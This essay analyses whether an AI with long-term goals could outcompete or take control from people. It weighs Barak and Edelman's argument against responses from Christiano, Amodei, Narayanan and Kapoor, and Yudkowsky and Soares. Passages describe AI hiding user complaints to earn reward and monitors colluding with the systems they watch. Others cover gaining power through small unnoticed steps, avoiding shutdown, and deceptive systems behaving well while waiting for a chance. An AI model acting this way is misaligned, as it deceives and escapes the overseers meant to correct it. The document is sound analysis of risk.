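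They expect most of AI's usefulness to come from short-term systems, partly because these are easier to train. An AI that is rewarded only at the end of a task learns little from attempts that fail partway. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about 35% of 10-action attempts reach the end, but only about 1 in 38,000 100-action attempts do. A company also can't return to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can.

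Finally, Barak and Edelman point out that people will have short-term AI too. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. If both have equally good engineers, the all-AI firm can win only through better strategy, where reasoning helps least. They conclude that AI could take control from people only if systems without long-term goals were much weaker than systems with them in several important fields, and they see little reason to expect this.

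Barak and Edelman's view of training has held up in part. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes rapid progress on tasks whose success is easy to check, and a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended work. Expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. But Barak and Edelman also wrote that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had achieved very limited success outside games and simple settings. Developers have since used it to make large gains in mathematics and programming.

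### What Swedish conscripts can tell us

Barak and Edelman's evidence about human leaders comes from Sweden, where the army tested young men before service. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó and his colleagues compared the scores of men who went into different occupations. The average man scores about 5 on the army's scale, with a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the average man |
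|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

The heads of the largest firms earned about 1.9 million kronor a year, three times as much as doctors, so firms evidently valued their work. Yet these leaders don't come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the average, as Barak and Edelman argue they would if the ability to process information were the key to leadership.

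Commenters on the essay objected that leaders also need charisma, experience and luck. Hardly anyone is exceptional in every way, so people selected on several traits average lower on each than people selected on that trait alone. Suppose that performance as a chief executive follows a bell curve, has a correlation of 0.25 with test scores, and otherwise depends on unrelated traits. If firms always hired the best one in a thousand, their chief executives would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in performance. Their test scores would average only 0.25 × 3.37, or about 0.84, standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the figure for the heads of large Swedish firms.

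In the same model, raising someone's score by ten standard deviations without changing their other traits would improve their performance by 2.5 standard deviations, which is a very large gain. Nobody knows whether the relationship holds that far beyond the human range, but the Swedish averages don't rule it out. The scores in the table also rise with the size of the firm, which is some evidence that ability matters in the job. Edelman accepted in the discussion that the point about chief executives may be the weakest in the essay. He added that short-term AI might give an ordinary leader the same advantages a cleverer one would have had.

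Test scores also don't measure how much information an AI could take in. One commenter guessed that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, could read about 1,000 pages of company reports in a day, all of them other people's summaries. An AI running Amazon could take in roughly 30 million times as much, including the records of individual customers. Short-term AI could do that reading for a human chief executive, but someone would still have to combine the results. If combining them well takes more reading than a person can manage, the AI-run firm has an advantage. If the short-term systems can set the strategy together, they have become a long-term planner and the human contributes little.

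### Winning without foresight

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, shared the essay's doubts that an AI would outwit humanity through elaborate schemes. But he thought people could lose control of AI systems that were no better than humans at long-range planning. For example, a company might train its AI to write software by rewarding good results, such as few complaints from users in the first hour. The AI could then earn rewards by hiding the complaints. As AI did more of the work, people would need other AI systems to catch such tampering, but those systems might join in if they had similar faults. Christiano put the overall risk of catastrophe at around 10% to 20%.

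This is a problem for the contest between two firms, which assumes that the human chief executive's AI engineers do what the chief executive wants. Kosoy added that even short-term goals, such as preventing a hack, can be hard to specify. One of the essay's authors replied that hacking is fairly well defined, since experts already catalogue security flaws and anyone can check whether an attack works. That is true of software, but it is much harder to check that a laboratory's precautions against a dangerous virus have no gaps.

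Another commenter thought that an AI might not need a particular plan to take over. An AI that can't foresee which opportunities will arise can still collect money, computers and influence, which are useful for almost any goal, and act once it is strong enough. Others suggested quicker routes, such as breaking into computer networks or inventing a powerful technology. These are engineering tasks with results the AI could check for itself, which is the kind of work where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest.

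One of the authors answered that a power-seeking AI with only human-level foresight would be one more ambitious actor in a world that already has many. The authors thought that what restrains ambitious people, such as cooperation among their rivals and the threat of retaliation, might restrain it too. This is a good answer if the rivals' AI is reliable and about as capable as the power-seeking one. It is weaker where attack is easier than defence, because whoever struck first would then have the advantage even if both sides had equally good engineers.

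### Muddling through at machine speed

Lindblom gave another reason to doubt that gaining power takes foresight. He wrote in 1979 that quick small steps can change things faster than rare large ones, because small steps provoke less opposition and so governments can take more of them. An actor that grows by 1% a week grows by 68% in a year, more than it would gain from a single leap of 50%.

One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay described how an AI with only short-term goals could behave as though it were pursuing a distant one. The AI would write a long-term plan, carry out the first step, and then write a new plan, so each of its tasks would be short. Lindblom's administrator handles inflation in much the same way, but far more slowly.

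An AI could also try many steps at once by running many copies of itself, but quick feedback would help it more than additional copies. If the results of trials follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 simultaneous trials will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations better than the typical one. If the AI instead splits the 1,000 trials into ten rounds of 100, each starting from the best result of the previous round, it gains about 2.5 standard deviations per round, for a total of 25. This assumes that the gains keep adding up and that the AI can tell which trial was best, though in politics the best-looking result may be due to luck.

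Barak and Edelman doubted that AI would learn much on the job. They estimated that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (fragments of words) in a year, while an AI trains on perhaps a trillion, which would take the worker 500,000 years (they mistakenly write 5 million). But the amount of text is a poor measure of how much an AI learns from trying something. One line reporting that customers ignored a new product may give it information that it could not get from any amount of older text.

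The outside world limits how fast the AI could go through these rounds. If reasoning takes a time *r* in each round, waiting for results takes *w*, and the AI reasons *s* times faster than people, then it completes rounds faster by a factor of

(r + w) / (r/s + w).

A programmer who spends nine hours writing code and one hour testing it would work almost ten times faster with unlimited reasoning speed. A government that spends one month designing a policy and nine months waiting for its effects would move only 11% faster with the same improvement.

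In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the program AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop. Engineers couldn't safely let a car that drove badly learn from a million trips on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, because societies won't accept the harm from scaling them up quickly.

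Irreversible errors are a further obstacle. Lindblom's method relies on repairing mistakes, but if people discover that an AI is seeking power, they may switch it off before it can repair anything. If each trial carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of this, the AI has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 trials and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. To have a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 trials, it would have to reduce the risk to about 1 in 95,000 per trial. It could rehearse some steps in private, such as finding a flaw in a common program by repeatedly attacking its own copy, but it can't rehearse a change of government this way.

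Small steps may also escape notice. Lindblom relied on neglected groups to speak up when a policy hurt them, but an AI that gained influence through thousands of ordinary purchases and contracts might never give anyone a clear reason to object.

Monitoring would make this harder, but developers could respond to what they find in a way that favours systems that wait. Christiano imagined that 95% of AI systems care only about short-term results and 5% have long-term goals. The 95% tamper with measurements whenever that improves their short-term results, so developers catch them and train the behaviour away. The 5% behave well while they wait for a better chance, and make up a growing share of the systems in use. Christiano thought it speculative but plausible that training would produce such systems.

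### Who is near the ceiling?

An absolute limit on foresight protects people from a better planner only if they are already close to that limit. If no one, human or AI, can forecast a market more than ten days ahead, an AI can gain at most one day on people who can forecast nine days ahead, but up to eight on people who can forecast only two. The limit also applies to anyone trying to stop the AI, since they can't foresee its moves more than ten days ahead.

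People are probably much closer to the limit in some subjects than in others. AI and the best human forecasters are nearly tied on short-range questions, but that doesn't show how close either is to the limit. Nobody has measured the limit, or how far people are from it, for choices among policies with effects over many years.

A small lead can be valuable too. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay noted that an army could gain a major advantage by predicting the weather one day further ahead than its enemy. Small leads also add up over many contests, as in Gwern's arithmetic, and they add up faster for someone who can reinvest the winnings. A gambler who bets a tenth of her money at even odds on each of 1,000 unrelated questions, and is right 55% of the time, typically ends up with about 150 times what she started with. Her gains would slow in a real market, because prices would move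 against her as her bets grew.

Much better foresight doesn't guarantee power either, since an AI could forecast better than any government and still have no soldiers or money. An AI could also outbuild people while forecasting no better than they do, so Barak and Edelman's first premise could be true and their conclusion false.

### How much do the limits protect people?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that other factors limit progress once intelligence is plentiful. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes the passage in which he borrows this idea from economics, with the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from more pilots. Amodei named five limiting factors: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict,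 constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics.

Amodei expected intelligence to get round some of these limits eventually, for instance by finding experiments on cells that could replace slower ones on animals. A critic in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, thinks he still underestimates this, and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks are unavoidable. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers, for example, the worry that AI might need millions of records of people doing each job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not prevent it.

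None of this makes AI safe, and Amodei doesn't claim it does. In an interview quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some tasks than 100 million geniuses. But 100 million geniuses working together would be a formidable opponent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the AI he described in 2024, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, is already capable enough to raise concerns for civilisation. One of his five limits, the need to obey laws and avoid harming people, is also weaker for a hostile AI. He counted it as a limit because a well-behaved AI would respect it. A fixed-goal AI might not, in which case the only limit of this kind would be the resistance it met.

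Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how capability becomes power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor, like Barak and Edelman, think AI should be compared with people who use AI. They accept that AI may become more capable indefinitely, and want to stop it from turning capability into power. For example, developers could give each system only the access its job requires and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

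Narayanan and Kapoor think that people's slowness matters in only a few activities, such as chess and the control of nuclear reactors, and that engineers can build narrow tools for the fast parts of reactor control. Fast incrementalism is a reason to doubt that slowness matters so rarely. Someone who can correct course a hundred times while a rival does so once has an advantage even if no single decision is urgent. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that faster thinking adds little when most of the time between corrections is spent waiting.

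In a position published with Bommasani in November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They think analysis should start with a bottleneck and ask whether it can be removed. If slow clinical trials hold back new drugs, for example, regulators might be able to redesign the trials or replace some of them with computer simulations. Removing bottlenecks could also speed up a hostile AI. A bank that let software approve large payments within seconds would save its customers time, but its staff would have less time to notice a suspicious payment. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient to harm from AI, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence.

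Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't think any such defence would hold against a far more intelligent opponent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that someone playing a leading chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. They expect humanity to lose to a superintelligence in the same way, perhaps by means as unfamiliar to people today as guns were to Aztec soldiers. Their argument doesn't depend on the AI having a comprehensive plan. In their illustrative story, an AI gathers resources and human helpers along the way, though they stress that real events would go differently.

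The chess comparison shows that people can sometimes predict a winner without predicting how the game will go. But chess players start with equal forces, and a person could beat the program if it started with few enough pieces. An AI with no army, factories or legal rights would also start at a disadvantage, and nobody knows how far its intelligence would make up for that. Hernán Cortés needed more than guns to defeat the Aztecs. He had many thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population of the Aztec capital. This history is only limited reassurance, because an AI might also find human allies.

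The table gives what would have to be true about the limits for each position to be right.

| Position | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Barak and Edelman: a long-term AI would have no decisive advantage over people with short-term AI | Gaining power depends on foresight over long periods, people with AI tools are already near the limit of such foresight, and their tools are reliable |
| Amodei: returns to intelligence diminish, but powerful AI is still dangerous | The limits slow AI down a great deal, but leave room for it to become far more capable than people |
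| Narayanan and Kapoor: people can stop capable AI from becoming powerful | The slowest steps lie outside the AI, and people keep control of them even as they redesign their institutions |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: superior intelligence is enough to win | The limits leave open at least one route to power that the AI can find and people can't close in time |

Investors could partly test this by setting up the two firms in Barak and Edelman's contest and comparing their profits over several years. If the firm run entirely by AI won repeatedly, that would be strong evidence against Barak and Edelman's view. A loss would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because a firm has to win customers and obey the law, and an AI seizing power might do neither.
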